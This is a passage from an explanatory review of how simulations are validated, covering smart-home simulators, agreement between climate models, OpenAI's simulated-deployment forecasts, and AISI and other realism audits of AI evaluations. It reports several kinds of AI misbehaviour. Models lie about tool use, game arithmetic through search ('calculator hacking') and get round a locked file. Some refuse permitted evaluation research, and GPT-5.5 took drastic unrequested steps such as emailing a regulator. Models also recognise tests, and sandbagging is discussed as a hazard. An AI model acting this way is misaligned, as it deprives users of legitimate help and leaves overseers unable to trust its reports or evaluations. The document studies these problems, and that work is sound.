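The team froze these estimates, then tested them on a setup in which opening or closing a door triggered a lamp. They had calibrated this setup with virtual devices but never with real ones. They ran 132 trials over eleven sessions, three in natural light and eight with curtains controlling the light. The original passes in these sessions came from the home's software running virtual devices, not from SimuHome. The test therefore shows whether the team could predict failures that appear when real devices replace virtual ones, which is a narrower question than whether they could predict a simulator's false clearances.

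They compared their predictions with those of simpler methods using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure and 0 for a pass). Lower scores are better.

| Method of prediction | First three sessions | Last eight sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass, with a 1% risk of failure | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| One failure rate for each arrangement of devices and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
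| Table of measured delays for each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Zhan and colleagues' grouped estimates | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The grouped estimates beat the single failure rate in all eleven sessions, but six of the last eight produced exactly the same sequence of results and so added little new evidence. In seven of the last eight sessions, the table of measured delays did better than the grouped estimates. Zhan and colleagues hypothesise that such a table works best when conditions stay the same, while their own method works better when conditions change. The table's better performance suggests that measuring the delay on each device may be the best way to predict the effects of a false assumption about a delay.

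The results depended on the equipment. At two more sites, an office and a second home, 200 trials produced no false clearances in completion, reported state or final state. The relays there report a change only after the device confirms it, so the software could not report success too early. The team recorded no verdict on the light itself after a short delay, because the cameras at these sites could not time events precisely enough.

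The study's evidence about prediction comes from one home and one arrangement of devices. It doesn't show how often false clearances occur in other homes, and it doesn't cover locks or heaters, whose failures could hurt someone. The study does show that a team can measure the gap between a simulated pass and a real one if it defines success precisely and uses an instrument it has checked.

### Lloyd's case for agreement between models

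When physical trials are impossible, agreement between models can look like the next best evidence. The ecologist Richard Levins defended this idea in 1966. He argued that every model of a complicated system contains false simplifications, but if several models with different simplifications lead to similar results, those results probably don't depend on any one simplification.

Lloyd (2014), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, set out conditions under which agreement among models should count as confirmation, using climate models as an example. In 58 simulations, fourteen models that include greenhouse gases reproduced the twentieth century's warming of about 0.8°C. Five models that included only natural causes, such as volcanoes, produced temperatures that were too low. The greenhouse models share an account of how these gases absorb and emit heat, which Lloyd calls their causal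 core, but they represent clouds and ocean mixing differently.

She argues that the agreement supports the causal core because the other assumptions have their own evidence. For example, observations of clouds support the cloud formulas. Laboratory experiments going back to John Tyndall in the nineteenth century also support the core directly. Each model is then like another experiment on the core under different conditions.

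Lloyd distinguishes this from agreement between measurements. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin used 13 methods to estimate Avogadro's number, which gives the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Their agreement was persuasive because the methods had so little in common that they were unlikely to share an error. Lloyd doesn't ask for that much independence between climate models, since they are supposed to have the same core.

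Her argument is about explaining past warming, where scientists can compare the models with recorded temperatures. A safety team modelling an event that has never happened has no such record. It can still meet her other condition by finding independent support for the assumptions, but that is the work it may have hoped to avoid by relying on agreement between models.

### Shared code and Dethier's reply

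Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, had already questioned how much climate models differ. They found 118 articles in six leading journals that treated agreement as a reason for confidence, but found hardly any method for checking whether the models were independent. New research groups had often started from another group's model, because writing one from scratch was slow and expensive. Groups also shared ideas, data and staff. Among the 23 models in a major international report of 2007, some were newer versions of others, and some differed only in how finely they divided the globe.

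Independence is hard to measure from outputs alone. Two accurate models will give similar results even if they work in completely different ways, so a measure based on outputs would wrongly treat them as dependent. Pirtle and colleagues suggest examining the models' physics, parameters, simplifications, data, computer code and history. At a minimum, they say, the models must be able to disagree.

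The philosopher Corey Dethier accepts that climate models have a lot in common but denies that this makes their agreement worthless. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, starts from a formula that can be written more simply as

L = K × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

L is how many times more likely the whole set of results is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Each r is the same ratio for one model's result, and K corrects for similarity between the models. K is 1 if the results are independent, and less than 1 if a shared error would explain the agreement better than the truth would.

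In his example, ten models each provide very weak evidence (r = 1.5). He also supposes that a false hypothesis would explain the agreement five times as well as a true one (K = 0.2). The ten ratios multiply to about 58, so L is still about 12. Someone who began with a belief of 0.5 in the hypothesis should raise it to about 0.92.

Dethier limits this to choices between hypotheses that can't both be true, such as whether a quantity lies inside or outside a given range. Agreement doesn't help in choosing between overlapping ranges. For example, if every model predicts that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by between 1.5 and 4.5°C, they all also predict warming of between 1 and 5°C. He thinks climate scientists are mostly interested in this second kind of choice. Similarly, agreement might help a safety team decide whether a car will stop within 50 metres, but not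 how narrow a range to put around its stopping distance.

His example shows that models can share a good deal and still give useful evidence together. But the answer depends heavily on K, and he calls his figures arbitrary, though he thinks they are pessimistic. If the ten models were exact copies, their agreement would be no more evidence than one model's result. L would be 1.5, K would be about 1/38 instead of 1/5, and the belief would rise only to 0.6. A team that doesn't know how much its simulators share can't tell where it falls between these two cases.

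Dethier also requires each model to be more likely to support a hypothesis when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. He thinks this is a safe assumption for climate models, unless there is specific evidence against it, because scientists have tested them extensively against data. A new simulator may not have been tested as extensively.

### Two simulators that never disagreed

Zhan and colleagues tried the same idea in their smart-home study by running 160 of the light trials in a second simulator, S5-HES. They already had the physical outcomes for these trials. The two simulators gave the same verdict in every case that both could evaluate, and both passed lights that the camera had recorded failing.

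This agreement provides no evidence under Dethier's formula. Both simulators passed every light, whether or not the real light had changed in time, so each r is 1, and their product stays 1 however many such simulators a team adds. Lloyd's condition also fails, because the timing assumptions built into both simulators had no independent support.

Requiring a pass from S5-HES as well as SimuHome lowered the false clearance rate, but only because some trials dropped out, not because S5-HES detected any failures. When the camera judged the light, SimuHome alone had 30 false clearances in 160 trials (18.75%), and the two simulators together had 21 in 120 (17.5%). S5-HES advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it couldn't judge the 40 trials with a delay of 0.05 seconds. For the state reported by the software, false clearances fell from 20 to zero for the same reason, so all 20 must have been among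 the 40 excluded trials.

This is one comparison of two simulators on a narrow set of tasks. Simulators with different assumptions about timing might have given conflicting verdicts, which would have been useful because it would have shown that at least one of them was wrong.

### How shared assumptions limit a second simulator

Suppose two simulators each miss 20% of the faults in a system (the figures are invented). If their misses are independent, both will miss a given fault with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so a team might reasonably think the second simulator is worth its cost.

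Now suppose that three quarters of each simulator's misses come from an assumption that both share. Both then miss the same 15% of faults. Each also misses another 5%, from among the remaining 85%. If those other misses are independent, the share of faults that both miss is

0.15 + 0.85 × (0.05 / 0.85)² ≈ 0.153

or about 15%. Adding more simulators with the same assumption hardly helps.

| Number of simulators | Faults that all miss if misses are independent | Faults that all miss if three quarters of misses are shared |
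|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 15.0% |

A physical test would do much better than the second simulator, even if it also missed 20% of faults, provided its misses were independent of the first simulator's. Together, the physical test and the first simulator would miss 4% of faults. Finding and correcting the shared assumption would do better still. If the faults it had hidden became as easy to detect as the others, each simulator would miss about 6% of faults, and the two together would miss about 0.35%.

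A team rarely knows what share of the faults its simulators miss are missed by both. It can use Pirtle and colleagues' list to decide where to look for shared assumptions, but to estimate how many faults those assumptions hide, it needs cases that both simulators passed and whose real outcome later became known.

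## Checking simulated deployments of language models against real use

Developers of language models can check a forecast of a model's behaviour within weeks of its release by counting how often it misbehaves. Before a release, they have usually relied on prompts that people wrote or selected to provoke bad behaviour. These prompts can reveal what a model might do wrong, but not how often it will do so in ordinary use. OpenAI now also simulates the release by running the new model on conversations that people had with an earlier one.

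The simulation assumes that the old conversations are representative of future ones, that tools such as web search respond as they would in real use, and that the model behaves as it would with real users. The last assumption can fail if the model shows evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises, or says, that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass and then misbehave after release.

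### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. OpenAI picks users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed details that could identify anyone. For each message, it deletes everything that follows in the conversation and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.

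For each kind of misbehaviour they want to track, the researchers choose grading instructions in advance, and another language model uses them to label the replies. The forecast is the share of replies that receive a given label. After the release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers' main trial was a forecast for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. They based it on conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about the use of tools. They also made forecasts for earlier releases in the GPT-5 series, whose outcomes were already known. In total they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

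The method simulates only one reply at a time, so the user's messages never change in response to the new model. For example, GPT-5.4 may have to answer a user's complaint about a sum GPT-5.2 got wrong, even if GPT-5.4 would have got it right. A similar assumption applies in NVIDIA's driving model when other cars keep to their recorded paths whatever the test vehicle does. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use.

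### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One is OpenAI's existing practice of testing its models on "challenging prompts", real messages that previously led a model to misbehave. The other, the previous-rate baseline, assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the old one.

In 13 cases over three releases, a type of disallowed content covered by the challenging prompts became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, which the prompts had never elicited from any of the models, so they predicted no change. Excluding those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the prompts in 7 out of 10. Across all the tracked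 behaviours, the simulation predicted the direction of large changes correctly 84% of the time.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares 60 predicted rates with the actual rates across three releases. The correlation between them was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

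The correlation is weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

The comparison with the previous-rate baseline was the researchers' main planned test. They scored each forecast by

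loss = −(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) / N

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies examined and K is how many of them showed the behaviour. The loss is larger when the forecast makes the real count more surprising. The simulation had a lower loss than the baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the test gave no support to the claim that it forecasts better overall (p = 0.66).

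| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

This score gives more weight to common behaviours. Compared with the baseline, the simulation gained about as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricating facts, and its poor forecast for calculator hacking was a large part of why it scored worse overall. Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it were a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behaviour 21-fold, whereas the baseline would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

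The simulation beat the baseline for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Safety teams most need to know about large changes, but nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change.

The researchers registered one set of forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but the day before any of them looked at the outcomes. The main results come from the second set. The first set did not beat the previous-rate baseline either. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two errors, both of which had made the simulation look better by comparison.

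### Separating errors in the environment from changes in the conversations

To find out why forecasts went wrong, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation a second time, on real conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. This gives three rates for each behaviour. F is the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, S is the simulated rate from GPT-5.4's own conversations, and P is the real rate. They are related by

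F / P = (F / S) × (S / P)

F and S come from the same model in the same simulated environment, so F/S shows the effect of using old conversations. S and P come from the same model and the same kind of conversations, so S/P shows the effect of the simulated environment.

In an invented example, the real rate is 20 in 100,000. The environment makes the behaviour half as common, so S is 10, but the old conversations provoke it twice as often as the new ones, so F is 20. The forecast is right even though both assumptions are false, as in the braking simulator with compensating errors. Williams and colleagues report that the two kinds of error can partly cancel each other out.

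The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the software that serves real users, and they say they have since dealt with the problem. The decomposition can't confirm this, because S/P combines every difference between the two environments.

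It also comes too late to correct the forecast, since S requires conversations with the released model. But a team can check the environment earlier by replaying the current model's conversations and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. This would reveal a fault that affects the current model, but it might miss one that matters only for something the new model does differently, such as using a tool the old model rarely used.

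Conversations also change between releases. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week while one model was in use than between adjacent models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have been better.

### What the comparison with real use can't test

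The comparison with real conversations uses new data, which the researchers looked at only after freezing their forecasts. In that respect it is a much stronger test than checking whether the simulation reproduces the conversations it started from. But it still tests the simulation's predictions, not any single assumption independently. The decomposition narrows down the source of an error, but both of its ratios depend on the model's simulated outputs.

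The same grader labels both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of the lies in each, the forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be half the true rate. The grader relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before replying, so it could miss misbehaviour that isn't evident there. People could estimate how much the grader misses by reading a random sample of replies. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had previously validated for its published safety reports, but they acknowledge that these graders may be imperfect.

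The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers showed afterwards that their audit would have detected it before that release. They found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations and conclude that no new kind of misalignment was more common than about 3 in 100,000. This assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

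OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### Whether the model notices the simulation

The researchers tested the assumption about behaviour by asking GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or evaluations. It labelled as evaluations about 5% of real conversations, a similar share of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test. It usually recognised the tests by obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mislabelled often involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

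In 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from alignment tests, GPT-5.2 stated in its chain of thought that it was being tested for alignment. It did so in only 0.018% of real conversations, and the rate in simulated conversations was much closer to the real one. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this experiment. A new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the experiment doesn't show whether the new model would notice this.

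Realistic tools are harder to provide. If an unreleased model could edit live files or send real messages, it might cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. They gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

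A detector based on GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated versions of the end of each session. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with it. Guessing would give 50%. The original session helps less if the new model's actions differ greatly from those in the session. The tool simulator also used GPT-5.4, so the detector might miss some of the simulator's mistakes, such as an unrealistic network error.

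### Replacing private conversations with public ones

People outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people who contributed them got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. The models, behaviours and grading stayed much the same, so the results show how much the choice of conversations matters.

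The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. Simulations using WildChat also predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. A longer analysis, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), used about 100,000 WildChat conversations to test five OpenAI models on 19 behaviours. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. In simulation, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real rate, although nothing like it had happened in the original conversations with older models.

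Sheahan and Carroll report that prediction errors were about 37 times as large for behaviour connected with tools and long tasks as for the other categories. Most predictions were close, so a few extreme misses probably account for much of that difference. WildChat contains few long tasks. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

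Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and the effect was larger for forecasts of concealed uncertainty. Outsiders would still need real rates from the developer to find out how accurate their forecasts were.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often a grader objected to their replies to WildChat messages. For 11 of these models, the ranking agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97) with published results from Petri, a tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. If so, both methods could rank models correctly for everyday faults and reveal little about sabotage. A less cautious explanation is that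 ordinary chats reveal how models behave when the stakes are high.

### The UK AI Security Institute's check of its test environment

A safety team can't wait for sabotage to appear in ordinary conversations, so it has to construct situations where sabotage is possible. In Petri, a language model called the auditor plays the user and invents the tools' responses, while another model, the target, attempts the task. A third model usually judges the transcript. The team then assumes that the target would behave the same way in a similar real situation.

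In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined part of this assumption at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. They wanted to know whether models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. After recording the messages sent by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they built an environment on top of Petri to imitate it.

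A model might recognise a test for two reasons. Environment-driven awareness comes from unrealistic surroundings, such as a tool response that looks fake. Task-driven awareness comes from the request itself. For example, a model asked to make its successor less inclined towards self-preservation may suspect a test no matter how realistic the files and tools are.

Researchers collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code for their normal work, summarised the tasks, and had three Claude models carry them out in a simulated environment. They then showed each model a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was the evaluation. A pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did best, answering correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two mostly scored below 50%.

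A score reliably below 50% would mean that the model could detect a difference between the transcripts but misinterpreted it. Still, when the researchers asked about one transcript at a time, the models labelled real and simulated transcripts as evaluations at similar rates. Together, these results suggest that these models found few clues during ordinary work that the environment was simulated.

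In the same environment, all the tested models still identified the sabotage scenarios as evaluations more often than they did real transcripts, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes. Since the environment had passed with ordinary tasks, the sabotage tasks were probably the main reason the models recognised the scenarios. AISI had no records of a real model receiving the same sensitive request at a real company, so it could not compare the scenarios with equivalent real use.

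Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven awareness would do less harm if models received the same tasks in real use, because they would be equally suspicious there. This is reasonable, but a model may learn over time that such requests are genuine, for example if an AI company regularly uses it for sensitive research.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by the three Claude models or by GPT-5, which they also tested in the sabotage scenarios. A language model flagged a few transcripts, but people read a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm. The pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research, and an open refusal is no evidence of whether a model would secretly sabotage the task. Similar refusals occurred outside the tests, where Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help AISI's researchers with their own work on evaluations.

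### Realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, turned this kind of comparison into a score. They pair a test transcript with each of n real transcripts and ask a language model which of the two is more realistic. The realism win rate is

W = k / n

where k is the number of pairs in which the judge prefers the test transcript. If the judge can't distinguish the tests from typical real use, W should be about 50%.

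They gave Sonnet 4.5 a programming task that it could not complete honestly, to see whether it would cheat by changing the tests that checked its code. The average realism win rate was 4.6% with standard Petri and 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model), tool definitions and code to work with. In one scenario where they studied the judge's reasoning, excessive tidiness appeared much less often as a reason for spotting the test once the auditor had these materials.

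The task again limited how much the real materials helped. In a scenario where a model learns of its impending shutdown and can prevent it, the real materials alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the materials raised it to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* similarly reports that, in conversations without code, a tool made individual user messages more lifelike, but whole audits remained recognisable from their narrative structure and harmful subject.

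Unusual conversations score badly on this measure even when they are real. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with each other, it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as fake. A low win rate therefore doesn't always mean that the simulation is unrealistic. The bias was weaker with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, so the score also depends on which model is used as the judge.

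### How realism changes measured behaviour

Results are mixed on whether more realistic tests find more misbehaviour. People often worry that models notice unrealistic tests and behave well, which makes them look safer than they are. If that were the only effect, more realistic tests should find more misbehaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated as they made tests more realistic, although their most realistic tests were still fairly easy to recognise.

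Gram is a system similar to Petri for testing Google's Gemini agents. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gram's developers found measured sabotage fell almost to zero when they made the environments more realistic and nudged the models less towards misbehaving. Some of the sabotage in the earlier tests may therefore have been a response to contrived situations. But both changes could have reduced it, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop was due to realism.

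Ahlqvist and colleagues made audits more realistic in two ways. In the first, critique refinement, a copy of the target model criticises each step the auditor plans. The auditor then revises the step, and another copy of the target picks the most lifelike version. This raised the realism win rate from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The second, DISH, runs the target inside a real coding program such as Claude Code and intercepts its messages.

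The same change raised scores for worrying behaviour in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered them for GPT-5.5. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator when it found wrongdoing and could not reach a responsible person. The more realistic audits rarely created that situation. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when the auditor made them openly, but was more likely to comply when they were part of routine work.

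Critique refinement changed how convincing the audits were, but it also made the auditor stray from the behaviour it was supposed to test. GPT-5.5's audits strayed most, and their score for following the original instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. A team that sees less misbehaviour in a more realistic audit has to check whether the model still had the same opportunity to misbehave.

Ahlqvist and colleagues held the task fixed by starting audits with the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions, then compared each result with the original session. Neither technique alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. In a similar, earlier check by AISI, older models could barely tell simulated sessions from real ones. Pairing identical requests may have made this comparison harder to pass, but newer models may also be better at spotting simulated environments. An environment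 that has passed such a check needs to be checked again when the target model changes.

### Continuing a real session

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) set out to measure overeagerness, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for. Each audit starts from a real coding session, and an auditor takes over partway through, so the auditor only has to keep the situation realistic instead of inventing it. Lim and Neo ran 900 audits, one for each combination of 100 public sessions, three models and three scenarios.

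A subset of 90 audits had a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions they continued. Audits that the same auditor built from scratch scored 0.29. Five of the 900 audits contained any sign that the target suspected a test, and in none did the target definitely state this suspicion. One of the 100 original sessions also contained such a sign.

Part of this realism comes from the design, because each transcript begins with genuine material and the auditor adds at most three exchanges. The 90 audits also came from only ten sessions. More seriously, all the sessions came from Claude Code, but none of the targets was a Claude model. A target might notice that another model had written its earlier replies and behave differently, and Lim and Neo did not test for this.

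In one scenario, the model being tested had to edit a file that turned out to be locked. All three models tried to get round the lock in 87% to 94% of sessions. This could mean that they ignore restrictions, or that they took the lock for an accidental fault. Lim and Neo tested these explanations by adding a written rule against changing locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, while Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. A team that took the first result as a forecast of deliberate rule-breaking would have been badly wrong about two of the three models.

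In another scenario, the auditor was supposed to leave a colleague's password or access token where the target might find and use it. The targets used it in 1% to 6% of sessions, but in some sessions they never ran a command that would have revealed it. Lim and Neo think the auditor's instructions, which they took from Gram, may have made it less likely to make sure the target saw the credential. If the same happened in Gram's own tests, the near-zero sabotage there may be partly due to a lack of opportunity.

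### When the judge is the model under test

Ahlqvist and colleagues used the target model to criticise the audit, choose its next steps and judge the final transcript. Involving the target makes sense because the audit is meant to find out what it can recognise, and a different model may notice different things. But when the same model selects the steps and scores the result, the score may improve because the audit has adapted to what that model scores highly. A judge that wasn't used to select the steps would give better evidence.

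A target that wanted to pass an audit and misbehave later would also have a reason to call obvious fakes realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and report no signs of it. They checked their judge of spoken suspicion against human labels for 65 transcripts, but did not validate the judges of realism or worrying behaviour this way.

A realism judge can also be too weak to detect fakes. A judge that guessed at random would give every fake a win rate of 50%. Teams can check for this by including fakes that a competent judge should detect, as Lim and Neo did with the audits built from scratch. The lower score for those audits shows that their judge could detect some fakes. But the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was also the auditor in both sets of audits, so it may have missed faults typical of its own writing.

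Lim and Neo also had a person check 30 verdicts on behaviour without seeing the judge's answers. In the scenarios involving the locked file and the colleague's credentials, the person agreed with every verdict they could decide on. In the third scenario, where the user asked questions and the judge looked for unrequested edits, the person agreed with only seven of ten. The judge had counted changes to comments and documents, which the person thought too minor. Lim and Neo kept the judge's stricter definition, so a team concerned only with changes to how the program works should expect a lower rate than they report.

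Even a perfect realism judge would not test the assumption about behaviour. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. A simulation in which every tool works might look normal, because tools usually do work, and still underestimate how often the model misbehaves. Conversely, a model may recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would in real use.

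The direct way to check a simulated deployment is to compare how the model behaves in it with how the model behaves in real use. OpenAI did this for its employees' coding sessions, and GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in both. Doing the same for sabotage of safety research would require enough real cases in which models had the opportunity to sabotage it to estimate a rate.

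## Testing the steps of a threat model

Real cases of sabotage are rare, and some harms have never happened. Nobody can stage an engineered epidemic or the takeover of a power grid to check the damage a threat model predicts, but a team can test some of the steps that such an event would require. It can find out whether untrained people can carry out a piece of laboratory work, or whether a language model can take control of a practice network, without making a weapon or attacking a company.

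### How a quantitative risk model is built

Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. They build their risk model in six stages, starting with the choice of scenarios. In cybersecurity, combining standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gives 560 possibilities, and they keep a small set that is plausible and mostly resembles past attacks. They break each scenario into steps and estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Next they choose benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI systems) and ask experts how much a system with a given score would change each estimate. Finally, they use a computer to combine the estimates into a yearly risk.

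For example, the modellers might ask how likely a criminal group is to develop a piece of malware if a certain coding problem is the hardest its language model can solve. They repeat the question for about five problems of increasing difficulty and interpolate between the answers. When a new language model comes out, they can look up which problems it solves and read off the risk. This saves a lot of work, as long as benchmark scores carry over to real attacks.

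The earlier formula covers a single path, on which every step has to succeed. If an attacker has several independent paths, with chances P₁, P₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

Modellers also have to decide how finely to divide an attack. Narrow steps are easier to test, and most benchmarks measure narrow skills. But Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed breakdown misses routes that an expert would have allowed for in an overall judgement. Experts may also imagine different methods when they estimate the same narrow step, so the product of their estimates may not describe any possible attack.

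### What one tested step does to the total

Suppose an attack has four steps, and experts put the chances of success at 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 (all figures here are invented). The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02

If a team tests the third step and revises its chance from 0.2 to 0.05, the total falls to 0.005. The total changes in the same proportion as the step, so it makes sense to test the step that the experts are least sure about. If their range is 0.4 to 0.6 for the first step and 0.02 to 0.4 for the third, the first can change the total by a factor of 1.5 and the third by a factor of 20.

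The team can combine test results with the experts' estimate instead of replacing it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how modellers can use Bayesian methods to do this with a small amount of data. Suppose the team gives the experts' estimate of 0.2 the same weight as ten trials with two successes. If 50 real trials then produce one success, the combined estimate is (2 + 1) / (10 + 50), or 0.05.

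The other three figures are still guesses. If each is too low by a factor of 1.5, the true total is about 0.017, more than three times the revised estimate. The model may also omit a route. If that route has a 0.01 chance of working, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.995 × 0.99), or about 0.015. Testing the listed steps won't show how likely an unlisted route is to work. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models omit some routes, but for simplicity they make no allowance for them.

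### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the right overall chance only if each figure is for attackers who have already completed the earlier steps. Suppose an attack has four steps, and half of all groups are skilled and have a 0.9 chance of success at each one, while the rest have a 0.1 chance. The average chance at each step is 0.5, and multiplying four of these averages gives about 0.06. But skilled groups complete all four steps about 66% of the time and the others almost never do, so the true overall chance is about 33%, or 0.33.

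A team could make this mistake even if all its measurements were accurate. If it tested each step on a new random sample of groups, it would measure a success rate of 0.5 for each step. But the success rate for the second step is 0.82 among groups that have completed the first, because most of those groups are skilled. Completing a step can also make later ones harder, for example if an early break-in alerts the defenders.

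Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. Modellers can also represent a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, as a separate quantity that affects several steps. But the cyber models by Murray and colleagues still omit some connections. For example, the researchers would expect more people to attempt an attack that is more likely to succeed, but they estimate the number of attackers separately.

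Tests of AI systems can also cause errors in several steps at once. If testers don't try hard enough to bring out a language model's abilities, or if the model deliberately underperforms, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will the estimates for every step that relies on them. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other single quantity if they included it in their models.

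### A laboratory trial with novices

In early 2025, language models began to outperform biologists on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Threat models of biological attacks often include a step in which someone with little training does practical laboratory work. A team that estimates this step from written tests assumes that a language model's knowledge helps novices in the laboratory.

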